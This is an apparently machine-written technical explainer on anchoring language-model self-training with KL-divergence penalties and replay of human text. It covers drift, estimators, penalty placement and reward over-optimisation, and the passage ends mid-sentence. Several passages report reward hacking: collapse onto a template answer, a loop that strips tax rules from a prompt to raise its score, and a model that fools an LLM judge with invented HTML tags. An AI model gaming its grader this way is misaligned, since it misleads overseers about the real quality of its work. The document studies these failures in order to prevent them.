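# Anchoring self-training to human data: reference-model penalties and replay of human-written text

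## How self-training drifts and what an anchor does

Self-training trains a language model on text it has written. The model answers a set of prompts, a grader scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use it because good human-written examples are scarce and because, on hard enough problems, no person may know the right answer. Over repeated rounds, the model can drift away from the human-written text it first learned from and lose useful abilities. An anchor is any part of training that pulls the model back toward a distribution grounded in human-written data.

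### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Pretraining sets those probabilities by having the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model, called a base model, continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well add a question about Germany.

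In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to raise the probability of those responses. Some qualities are easier to recognise than to demonstrate, so developers also collect judgements about which of two responses is better and train a second model, the reward model, to score responses to match those judgements. Where a task has a checkable answer, developers can replace the learned score with a verifiable reward, such as a unit test or an answer key.

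Reinforcement learning (RL) uses the score to update the model in training, which the RL literature calls the policy and treats as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy writes several responses, and the update raises the probability of those that score above average and lowers the probability of the rest. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats the recipe from OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model as canonical. That recipe starts with SFT on roughly 10,000 examples, then trains a reward model, then runs RL against it.

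Responses sampled from the current policy are on-policy data. Data from any other source, including people, other models and much older versions of the same model, is off-policy. RL mostly uses on-policy data, while SFT usually uses a fixed off-policy set.

### One round of the loop

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, built about as bare a self-training loop as one could ask for. The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in mathematics, and each round went like this:

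1. Generate. The model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems.
2. Grade. Nobody consults an answer key. For each problem a program finds the most common final answer, gives a reward of 1 to every solution that ends in it, and gives 0 to the others.
3. Train. The program subtracts the problem's average reward from each solution's reward, and one RL step changes the solutions' probabilities accordingly. If 20 of the 32 agree, the average is 0.625, so those 20 get a push of +0.375 each and the remaining 12 get −0.625.

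The updated model then starts on the next 16 problems. Other loops grade with a reward model, a test suite or the model's own written verdict, but the cycle is the same.

The reward in step 2 does not depend on whether the answer is correct. For a while this hardly matters, because answers that many samples agree on tend to be right. In training on DAPO, a set of 17,398 mostly competition-style problems, accuracy on separate test problems rose about as fast as it did with correct labels, peaked after some 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed. When it collapsed, the self-awarded reward and the policy's measured distance from the base model both jumped. Shafayat and colleagues found that the outputs had become near-random tokens followed by one template answer, almost regardless of the problem. Such outputs earn a high reward because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with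 itself.

### Three kinds of drift

Drift is not always harmful, since a model that learns to solve a new class of problems also moves away from its starting distribution. The harmful kinds are exploitation of the grader's errors, forgetting, and loss of variety. These often occur together but have different causes, and an anchor that helps with one may do little for another.

The template answer is a case of grader exploitation. Any imperfect grader gives high scores to some bad responses, and training makes those responses more common. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the measured reward keeps rising while true quality falls. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a small example in a loop that rewrote an agent's prompt instead of its weights. One inverted label made the agent's correct flagging of missing tax clauses look like a mistake, so the loop removed the tax rules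 from the prompt, and the score went up. Because the loop was optimising for that label, the error made the agent worse, whereas in a one-off evaluation it would only have produced one wrong number.

Such errors compound because each round changes what the next round grades. If the 20 agreeing solutions in the example above are wrong, the update makes the wrong answer more common, so the next majority is larger. Sharing weights between generator and grader worsens the problem because the two then tend to miss the same errors. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites work showing that rewards tied to a model's confidence favour its most confident mistakes.

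*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that the gap can widen even when every step passes an honest check. Suppose a program should output 1 on as many of 100 inputs as possible, and the grader has a fixed time limit. The starting program succeeds on all 100, but too slowly, so its measured score is 0. Each round substitutes a version that answers one more input instantly but fails outright on another. The measured score rises by one each round, reaching 50 after 50 rounds, while the true score falls from 100 to 50. The construction is artificial, but it requires no adversary or noise. A second evaluation with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, so the paper recommends running one periodically.

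Forgetting happens because all of a model's abilities share the same weights, while the objective contains only what the reward measures. An update that improves coding can therefore damage another ability without lowering the score. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, shows how the damage accumulates. If the updates that a loop accepts lower an unmeasured ability by μ on average, T campaigns of training lower it by μT. Lin's coding experiments are weaker support than the formula might suggest. Gains on the training problems failed to carry over to harder or non-English ones, which doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost an ability. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, describes a more direct route to forgetting, in which training on each round's synthetic data overwrites weights that earlier skills depended on.

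Unlike the other kinds of drift, loss of variety can occur even with a perfect grader. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that if one response scores highest, the policy that maximises reward puts all its probability on that response. A model asked for a poem would then write the same one every time. Once the policy stops writing a response, no later reward can bring it back, because the grader scores only what the policy writes.

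Narrowing can eventually destroy even the ability being trained. In a 200-step run on competitive programming, Lin saw the share of problems solved at the first attempt rise from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fall to nearly zero by the end. That was a single run, but shorter runs showed the same rise and fall across several seeds and two model sizes. Lin thinks RL first sharpened useful habits and then narrowed the policy around brittle ones.

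Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, explain drift by grouping solutions into strategies, sets of solutions whose probabilities rise and fall together under training. They prove, under assumptions about learning rate and response length, that common RL algorithms probably end up with nearly all their probability on one strategy per problem. They also prove that decent accuracy across many problems requires a minimum number of strategies. Training that leaves too few strategies therefore lowers accuracy, as happened in their experiments. In loops that also write their own questions, the questions can become less varied too, as they did in the self-play system R-Zero. Repeated training on unfiltered model text can end in model collapse, the progressive loss of the original data's diversity.

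However, a model can keep its outputs varied and still learn poorly. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that a Llama model kept more varied outputs than comparable Qwen models during RL on mathematics but generalised worse. Many of its correct answers came after reasoning that did not support them.

Compounding is less inevitable than the examples above imply, according to Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or misanthropy, and trained each generation on its predecessor's outputs. When every generation restarted from the original weights, the trait usually persisted or faded. Of 270 runs on model-written documents, 12 amplified it. Amplification became reliable when the weights carried over and the training method, direct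 preference optimisation (DPO), taught the model to prefer its own recent outputs to the original model's. Restarting from the original weights mostly removed this effect. The fine-tuning runs had no grader selecting the best outputs, so they provide little evidence about reward exploitation. They do suggest that recycled text alone is a weaker cause of drift than continual optimisation in one direction.

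### KL divergence and its two directions

Researchers usually measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outputs x,

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ).

The value is measured in nats. It is zero only if P and Q are identical. Swapping P and Q generally changes it, so it is not strictly a distance.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The reference model, here a copy of the policy saved before RL began, gives each a probability of 0.5. After some training, the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1.

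KL(policy, reference) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats

KL(reference, policy) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats

The gap looks modest. It becomes dramatic when the policy all but abandons an old response, or takes up one that the reference almost never gives:

| Change in the policy | Reference | Policy | KL(policy, reference) | KL(reference, policy) |
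|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours one response | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Nearly drops a response | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.999, 0.001 | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| Adds a one-in-a-million response | about 0.5, 0.5, 0.000001 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.11 |

The reverse KL, KL(policy, reference), penalizes the policy for adding unusual outputs. The forward KL, KL(reference, policy), penalizes it for dropping old ones, and that penalty grows without limit as the dropped response's probability approaches zero. Under reverse KL, the penalty for dropping a response is bounded, so a large enough reward can exceed it. For example, if the reference gives two responses equal probability, total collapse onto one of them has a penalty of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The dropped response adds nothing to the sum, but its probability moves to the other response, which produces the penalty. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on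 diffusion models, therefore slightly overstates the problem when it says that a policy can collapse to a single mode "without penalty" under reverse KL.

Forward KL therefore seems better than reverse KL at preventing forgetting and lost variety. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) supports this, reporting that models trained with reverse KL, or with no KL term, forgot old skills and scored worse on pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. But *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) got better results from reverse KL on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, probably because forward KL kept the outputs more random than the task required. The choice could reasonably depend on whether a developer wants many different attempts or a single good answer.

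Forward KL, however, protects only the distribution in its first argument. Lambert's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* shows that SFT minimises KL(data, policy), so if the data cover only a new task, SFT protects that task and leaves the old ones exposed. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. A policy with a single peak forgot less under forward KL, but a policy with several peaks, which more closely resembles a pretrained model, forgot less under reverse KL because it could move one peak and leave the rest in place.

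On-policy data itself gives some protection against drift. The policy trains on responses it already had a fair chance of producing, so each update tends to change the policy only slightly. Lambert cites experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which KL divergence from the initial model, measured only on the new task's prompts, predicted forgetting of old tasks with an R² of 0.96. In the same experiments, on-policy sampling accounted for RL's advantage over SFT. Small changes can still add up, as they did in the majority-vote loop that ended in template answers, which was on-policy throughout.

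### Where an anchor attaches

The most familiar anchor is a penalty in the training objective. Developers subtract β × KL(policy, reference) from the reward, where β sets the penalty's strength. Training estimates the divergence from the policy's own samples by comparing the log-probabilities the two models assign to them, so it needs no human text at this stage. The penalty can fail to prevent collapse, as it did for Shafayat and colleagues, who used a coefficient of 0.001. Huang and colleagues prove that a fixed penalty cannot stop a policy from concentrating on one strategy once that strategy's reward advantage is large enough relative to β.

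Another way to anchor the model is to add gradients from ordinary next-token training on human text to the RL update, as InstructGPT did with pretraining documents. This training minimizes the forward KL divergence from the human text to the policy, so it discourages the model from giving low probability to text that humans wrote. The usual penalty instead discourages the model from generating text that is unlikely under the reference model.

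Finally, developers can add human examples to the self-training data as prompts, demonstrations or guides for the questions the system writes. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) found that a small amount of human data kept self-written questions stable in length and variety.

Of these, the penalty has the least direct connection to people, because a reference model is only as grounded in human data as its own training was. According to Lambert, the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model and sometimes an earlier RL checkpoint. InstructGPT's fine-tuning examples were mainly human-written. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, uses about a million examples, mostly from other models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. A penalty toward that fine-tuned model would hold a policy to GPT-4o's habits at least as firmly as to any person's. DeepSeek R1's main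 RL stage began after fine-tuning on filtered samples from an earlier RL checkpoint. Anchoring to web text instead does not fully solve the problem either, because models now write a growing share of it, as Roe and colleagues note.

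## The KL penalty toward a frozen reference model

In the standard KL penalty the reference model is frozen, meaning that its weights stay fixed throughout training. For a given prompt, let π(y) be the policy's probability of response y, ref(y) the frozen copy's probability of the same response, and r(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π, ref),

averaged over the training prompts. The coefficient β is a price in units of reward per nat. At β = 0.1, moving one nat further from the reference is worth it only if the move brings more than 0.1 of extra reward.

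### The optimal policy

The best possible policy under this objective has a simple formula. Writing out the KL divergence and gathering the terms gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / [ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)] ).

The expression in square brackets would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1. Dividing it by its total, Z = Σ ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), produces one:

π\*(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

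Substituting π\* gives J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π, π\*). The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimum. Lambert calls π\* the "reward-tilted reference". It is the reference distribution with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled to sum to 1.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 and rewards 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1 the multipliers are e⁰ = 1, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e³ ≈ 20.1 (halving β would square them). Multiplying each reference probability by its multiplier gives 0.70, 0.79 and 0.20, which add up to 1.69. Dividing by that total gives the new probabilities, 0.41, 0.47 and 0.12.

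| | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 3) | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0 |
| β = 5 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| β = 1 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 2.07 | 2.21 |
| β = 0.1 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 1 | 3.00 | 4.61 |

Reducing β from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the divergence by about seven, so the divergence is quite sensitive to β. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on π\* as dividing β by ten, which is one reason to be careful about reusing a value of β from another project.

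At the optimum, every answer has the same reward after the penalty is subtracted. For β = 1, answer C has a reward of 3 and a penalty of ln(0.119/0.01) ≈ 2.48, leaving 0.52. Answer A has a reward of 0, but the policy gives it less probability than the reference does, so its penalty is negative, also leaving 0.52. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* derives this property in general. Because no answer is above average, RL stops changing the policy unless someone lowers β or replaces the reference.

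An answer with zero reference probability stays at zero, because zero times any multiplier is zero. Giving it any probability would make the KL divergence infinite. Language models almost never assign an exact zero, so the practical limit comes from sampling. If the example had a fourth answer with a reference probability of one in a billion and a reward of 5, π\* would give it 98% of the probability at β = 0.1. But a policy that starts from the reference would need about a billion attempts to write that answer once, and until then training can't learn from its reward.

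So a trained policy can fall well short of π\*. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, measured the shortfall on a small GPT-2 model, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. They estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training samples, the policy's reward was still clearly below the optimum for the same KL divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap. They could not estimate the optimum for large divergences because it would have taken too many samples.

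### From melodies to language models

The KL penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises its reward minus a penalty for deviating from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, brought it to networks that generate sequences. They trained a small recurrent network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, froze a copy, and then ran RL with rewards for obeying textbook rules of composition. In the original network's output, 63% of notes were in excessively repeated runs. RL with the frozen copy cut that to nearly zero. When they trained on the rules alone, the frozen copy gave the resulting notes an average probability of about 0.026, no better than a random choice among the 38 possible actions.

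Listeners preferred all three anchored variants to the original network. Of the three, they least liked the one that stayed closest to the songs, so more anchoring was not always better.

*Sequence Tutor* also shows why the penalty is a KL divergence and not just a bonus for text that is likely under the reference model. The negative of KL(π, ref) is the average of ln ref(y) plus the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its choices are. With only the first term, the best policy always picks the single highest-scoring option. Adding the entropy term makes the best policy spread its probability over multiple options.

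Jaques and colleagues had less success when they used the same method to generate drug-like molecules, written as strings of letters. The network learned to score highly by writing the single letter N or a long row of carbon atoms, and the researchers had to add rules against both. Even with these rules, the molecules became simpler, and one measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. Carbon was already common under the reference, so the penalty did little to discourage it.

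Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 with a reward model trained on human choices among four continuations. They subtracted β · ln(π(y)/ref(y)) from each response's reward. They said this term keeps outputs varied and keeps the policy in the range where the reward model's scores are valid. In the style tasks it was also part of the task definition, because the labellers judged only whether a continuation was happy or descriptive, and the penalty had to keep the text coherent. Without it, the sentiment policy continued passages of fiction with strings such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". The reference model for these tasks had been trained on human writing, first web pages and then books.

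An accident during the project shows what the penalty protects. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish, but it also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the policy optimised for negative sentiment while staying close to natural language. It soon wrote only sexually explicit text, whatever the prompt, because labellers had been told to rate such text very low. The team was asleep and found out when training had finished. The penalty kept the output fluent throughout but did not keep the content acceptable, because human text contains plenty of unacceptable content for a reward to amplify.

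### Adjusting β during training

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore fixed the divergence and let β vary. After each batch, their controller computed the relative error

e = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL,

clipped it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplied β by 1 + 0.1e. Suppose the target is 6 nats and the policy is at 9. The relative error is 0.5, the clip reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. If the policy stays too far away, β doubles after about 35 such updates. When the policy is closer than the target, β falls.

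They used a target of 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment, in continuations of at most 24 tokens. At 6 nats, a typical sample from the policy is about 400 times as probable under the policy as under the reference. That is a large shift for about a sentence of text, but people still preferred the results to the original model's about 86% of the time.

A KL target controls how far the policy moves from the reference model, but not how its behaviour changes. Of two policies at 6 nats, one might have changed its tone while the other started copying a stock phrase. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* implements the adaptive rule, but according to Lambert, developers have mostly gone back to a small constant β, and many recipes with verifiable rewards use no penalty.

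### Estimating the divergence from samples

An exact KL divergence would require a sum over every possible response. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens there are about 10¹¹³ continuations of 24 tokens, so training uses samples:

1. The policy writes a response.
2. The policy and the reference each process that response, and the program records the log-probability that each model gave to every token in it.
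3. The program subtracts the reference's figure from the policy's, token by token, and adds up the differences.

Suppose the policy gave three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, and the reference gave them 0.25, 0.6 and 0.4. The differences in log probability are +0.69, +0.41 and −0.69, which add up to 0.41. At β = 0.1, the response's penalty is 0.04.

This estimate is right on average but noisy. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out that it can even come out negative, which a true KL divergence never does, and proposes an estimator that computes part of the average exactly. Most RL libraries use a cheaper remedy from a blog post. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three formulas, all based on the ratio ρ = ref/π for a sample drawn from the policy:

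- k1 = −ln ρ, the plain difference of log-probabilities;
- k2 = ½ (ln ρ)², which is never negative but has a biased average;
- k3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ, which is never negative and has the right average.

k3 includes the term ρ − 1, which averages to zero over the policy's samples, so it cancels much of the noise without changing the mean. On two normal distributions with a true divergence of 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, against 1.42 times for k3. Schulman concluded that k3 looked strictly better than k2, which is fair if the goal is to monitor the divergence. But training uses the divergence's gradient, which an estimator can get wrong even if its average is correct.

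### Why the placement matters

A program can use the estimate in two places. It can subtract the estimate from the reward as a plain number, in which case the RL update makes heavily penalised responses less likely. Or it can add the estimate to the loss and differentiate it directly, as GRPO does. (GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization, is DeepSeek's RL algorithm, which grades each response relative to others for the same prompt.)

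Changing the policy alters a KL estimate averaged over its samples in two ways. Each sample's value changes, and so does the chance of drawing it. Differentiating the estimate as a loss captures only the first effect, and putting it in the reward captures only the second. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, warned that several open-source projects had overlooked this and that using the estimate as a loss generally gives the wrong gradient.

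The two-response example from the introduction shows the size of the error. The reference gives each response a probability of 0.5, the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the divergence is 0.37 nats. At this point, the divergence grows at a rate of 0.20 nats per unit increase in the policy's log-odds in favour of the first response. A correct penalty should therefore push the log-odds down with a force of 0.20, before multiplication by β. The actual forces are as follows.

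| Estimator | Average value (true: 0.37) | Force when in the reward (correct: 0.20) | Force when in the loss (correct: 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.28 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| k3 | 0.37 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

In the loss, k1 exerts no pull toward the reference on average and only adds random noise. In the reward, k3 pushes the policy away from the reference because it is large for responses the policy underuses. Here it is 2.39 for the rare response and 0.14 for the common one. Used in the loss, that large value would make the rare response more likely, but deducting it from the reward makes the response even rarer because the policy earns less reward for writing it.

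Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with β from 0.05 to 1. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β. With k1 in the loss, training should have behaved as it does without a penalty. Some runs did, but others, including most of the Llama runs, became unstable. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss.

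Of these two, k1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, it gave Qwen a relative gain of about 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which Qwen had not trained on. Llama instead gained more on mathematics (16%) than on the sciences (4%). The science tests have only about 100 to 150 questions each. It seems reasonable to believe that the correct gradient helps, but too early to conclude that it helps generalisation in particular.

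The case against k3 in the loss is also weaker if the purpose is to limit drift. In the two-response example, its force of 0.40 is exactly the gradient of the forward KL divergence, KL(ref, π), which penalises dropping old responses. Shah and colleagues show that this holds token by token in longer text, except that the preceding tokens come from the policy rather than the reference model. They also found that models trained this way stayed closer to the reference in forward KL than models trained with k1 in the reward. So GRPO's standard penalty is a biased version of the reverse KL penalty, KL(π, ref), but it approximates the forward KL penalty fairly well. Forward KL may be better suited to preventing forgetting, though their tests did not measure forgetting broadly enough to settle that.

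The penalty also did not improve these models in ordinary on-policy training. For both stable placements, a smaller β gave better scores, and in an experiment on code reasoning, the run without a penalty did best. The penalty was useful in asynchronous training, where the samples come from versions of the policy 5 to 20 updates old. Training without a penalty became unstable there, and either stable placement with a β of just 0.005 prevented the instability.

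### Correcting k3

In the table, the two forces for k3 add up to the right answer, −0.20 + 0.40 = 0.20, so a program could fix the problem by using the estimate in both the reward and the loss. Shah and colleagues tried this on Qwen, and it worked better than using k3 only in the loss.

*DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025)*, the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, makes the same per-token correction inside the loss by multiplying k3 by π/π_old, where π_old is the version of the policy that wrote the response. If the policy has not changed since then, this ratio equals 1 and leaves the penalty's value unchanged. But the ratio still has a derivative, which supplies the missing effect of changing the sampling probabilities. *EMA Policy Gradient (2026)* gives a short proof that, after cancellation, each sampled token's contribution to the gradient has the correct weight, ln(π/ref).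 If the samples are somewhat old, the ratio also corrects for the mismatch between π_old and π.

The correction matters most for tokens that the policy makes far less likely than the reference does. Suppose the reference gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.001. If the policy samples that token, ordinary k3 in the loss pushes its probability up with a weight of 499, while the corrected weight is 6.2. In its report, DeepSeek attributes noisy updates that accumulate and degrade later samples to these unbounded weights. That explanation is plausible, but DeepSeek introduced the correction alongside other stabilising changes, such as ignoring bad responses that have become too unlike the current policy's, so the correction's effect is hard to isolate.

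Even the corrected term ignores how an early token affects the divergence of the rest of the response by changing which later tokens are possible. If a response opens with a phrase in another language, most of the divergence comes after that phrase. A penalty in the loss treats each token separately and does not attribute the later divergence to the opening phrase, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* shows that reweighting by π/π_old does not fix this. The sum of k1 terms in the reward does include the later divergence.

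Putting the KL penalty in the reward can cause problems with GRPO, which divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. If all the responses to an easy problem are correct, their rewards are identical without a penalty, and they don't contribute to the update. With the penalty in the reward, the rewards differ only in their KL terms, and the division scales those differences to a standard deviation of one, however small β is. In the *Future-KL* experiments, GRPO with the penalty in the reward collapsed on all three model sizes. Shah and colleagues used algorithms that skip this division, which probably explains why they saw no collapse.

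The *Future-KL* method computes GRPO's normalised score from the task reward alone, then subtracts the accumulated future divergence. A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 64% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition within 16 attempts, against 51% with the usual penalty in the loss and 53% with no penalty. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the usual penalty did better than Future-KL, with 47% against 41%. *What Broke & Why (2026)*, a collection of practical lessons on RL, advises developers to put the penalty in the reward until libraries adopt the corrected k3. That advice looks risky for an algorithm that normalises rewards the way GRPO does.

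### The cost of a second model

The reference model occupies memory throughout training. A 7-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight takes up 14 gigabytes. The policy takes up about 112 gigabytes in a common setup because training also stores gradients and the optimiser's running averages. The frozen copy needs neither, so it adds roughly an eighth to the policy's memory use.

The reference model also has to process every response. Developers cannot compute its probabilities in advance, since the policy writes new responses in each round. Processing a response once takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on it. A simple RL step includes both generation and training, and the reference adds about a quarter to the total arithmetic. It usually adds less to the running time, because the policy must generate text one token at a time while the reference can score a whole response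 at once. The extra memory and computation are moderate, but Shah and colleagues note that some developers cite memory as one reason to drop the penalty.

### Where the penalty does not look

The objective averages the divergence over the training prompts, so if those are all mathematics problems, the penalty measures only how the policy's answers to mathematics problems have changed. The policy's French, legal summaries and refusals of dangerous requests could all change greatly without increasing the penalty.

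How serious this is depends on whether drift on the training prompts tracks drift elsewhere. In experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, divergence on the new task's prompts predicted forgetting of old tasks very well, which is encouraging. But they measured the forward divergence, KL(ref, π), while the penalty limits the reverse. The experiments also do not rule out that divergence stops predicting forgetting once training optimises against it.

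A second gap is that all the samples come from the policy, so a response it has almost stopped giving will rarely appear among them. Suppose the reference gives two responses with probability 0.5 each, and the policy has moved to 0.999 and 0.001. The true divergence is 0.69 nats, but a batch of 16 samples has a 98% chance of not including the second response. In such a batch, k1 gives 0.69 and k3 gives only 0.19. The average of k3 is still correct over many batches, because the rare sample scores 493 when it does appear. k3 had low noise in Schulman's tests because the two distributions were similar. Here its standard deviation is 23 times the true value, while that of k1 is about a third of it. A developer who monitors k3 could therefore see a low curve even though the policy has nearly stopped giving a response that makes up half of the reference's output.

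To extend the penalty to French or to legal summaries, a developer would have to add prompts of that kind, have the policy answer them, and score the answers under both models. Running the same formula over human-written text would not extend it. According to PyTorch's documentation for its k3 function, the result estimates a KL divergence only when the tokens come from the policy itself. For other text, the formula gives a non-negative number that matches neither direction of the divergence.

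Raising β does little to preserve abilities that the training prompts don't exercise, because it strengthens the penalty only on those prompts. This may partly explain why, when InstructGPT lost ground on public benchmarks, OpenAI had more success adding pretraining text than raising the KL coefficient.

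## What the penalty can and cannot do when the reward is wrong

On the prompts it covers, the KL penalty is meant mainly to keep the policy close enough to the reference model that the reward stays accurate. Finding out how far the policy can safely move requires measuring true quality throughout training, and paying people to judge enough responses is expensive.

### The over-optimisation curve

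Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human labels by using the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" standard and treating its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They took a policy that had been through SFT on human-written demonstrations, optimised it against a proxy, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. Only one set of experiments used a KL penalty.

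The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of KL(policy, starting policy), the gold score in RL followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d),

where a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. The peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for illustration, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when the divergence is 7.4 nats, and is back where it started at 55 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller b and nearly the same a. Lowering b to 0.4 in the example moves the peak out to 20 nats and raises it to 1.79.

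Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The curve for this method was R(d) = d · (a − b · d). They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). RL used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a safe budget for one method is a poor guide to a safe budget for the other.

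Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mostly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy trained only on cases where the longer answer was better will keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high proxy scores partly selects for high noise, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but does not fall.

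Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the RL formula also works well for methods such as DPO, which learn from preferences without a separate reward model. When GPT-4 judged quality, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Over-optimisation can therefore happen without a separate reward model.

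### An early stop or a better curve

In their one set of experiments with a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping the run early would have. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so the gap between them widened. They warned that the result could be sensitive to hyperparameters, and tested only one policy size and one proxy size.

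An automatic stop is still useful because developers normally can't see the gold score. But they have to choose the penalty weight β, which is about as hard as choosing when to stop.

Later results are more favourable to the penalty. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared it with no penalty and with gradient regularisation. Gradient regularisation penalises the squared size of the reward's gradient, which favours policies whose reward barely changes when their weights change. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on general instructions and on school mathematics.

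| Task and reward | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, learned reward (win rate) | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, language-model judge (accuracy) | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Mathematics, answer key (accuracy) | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Mathematics, answer key (accuracy) | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

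The 1.9% is a dramatic drop from the 37.5% the model scored before training. In similar runs with a smaller model, the policy learned to fool the judge with unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags. The collapse doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, because stopping early might also have avoided it. The instruction-following result is better evidence against them, since Ackermann and colleagues stopped those runs early and the penalty still helped. Some of that advantage may come from tuning, because they searched for the best penalty strength and the unpenalised runs had no equivalent setting to tune.

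When the reward came from an answer key, the penalty made no real difference to the larger model and lowered the smaller model's score by eight points. This fits with many developers' decision to drop the penalty when the reward is verifiable.

The safe distance should also depend on how much preference data went into the reward model. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, the gain in true reward is at most

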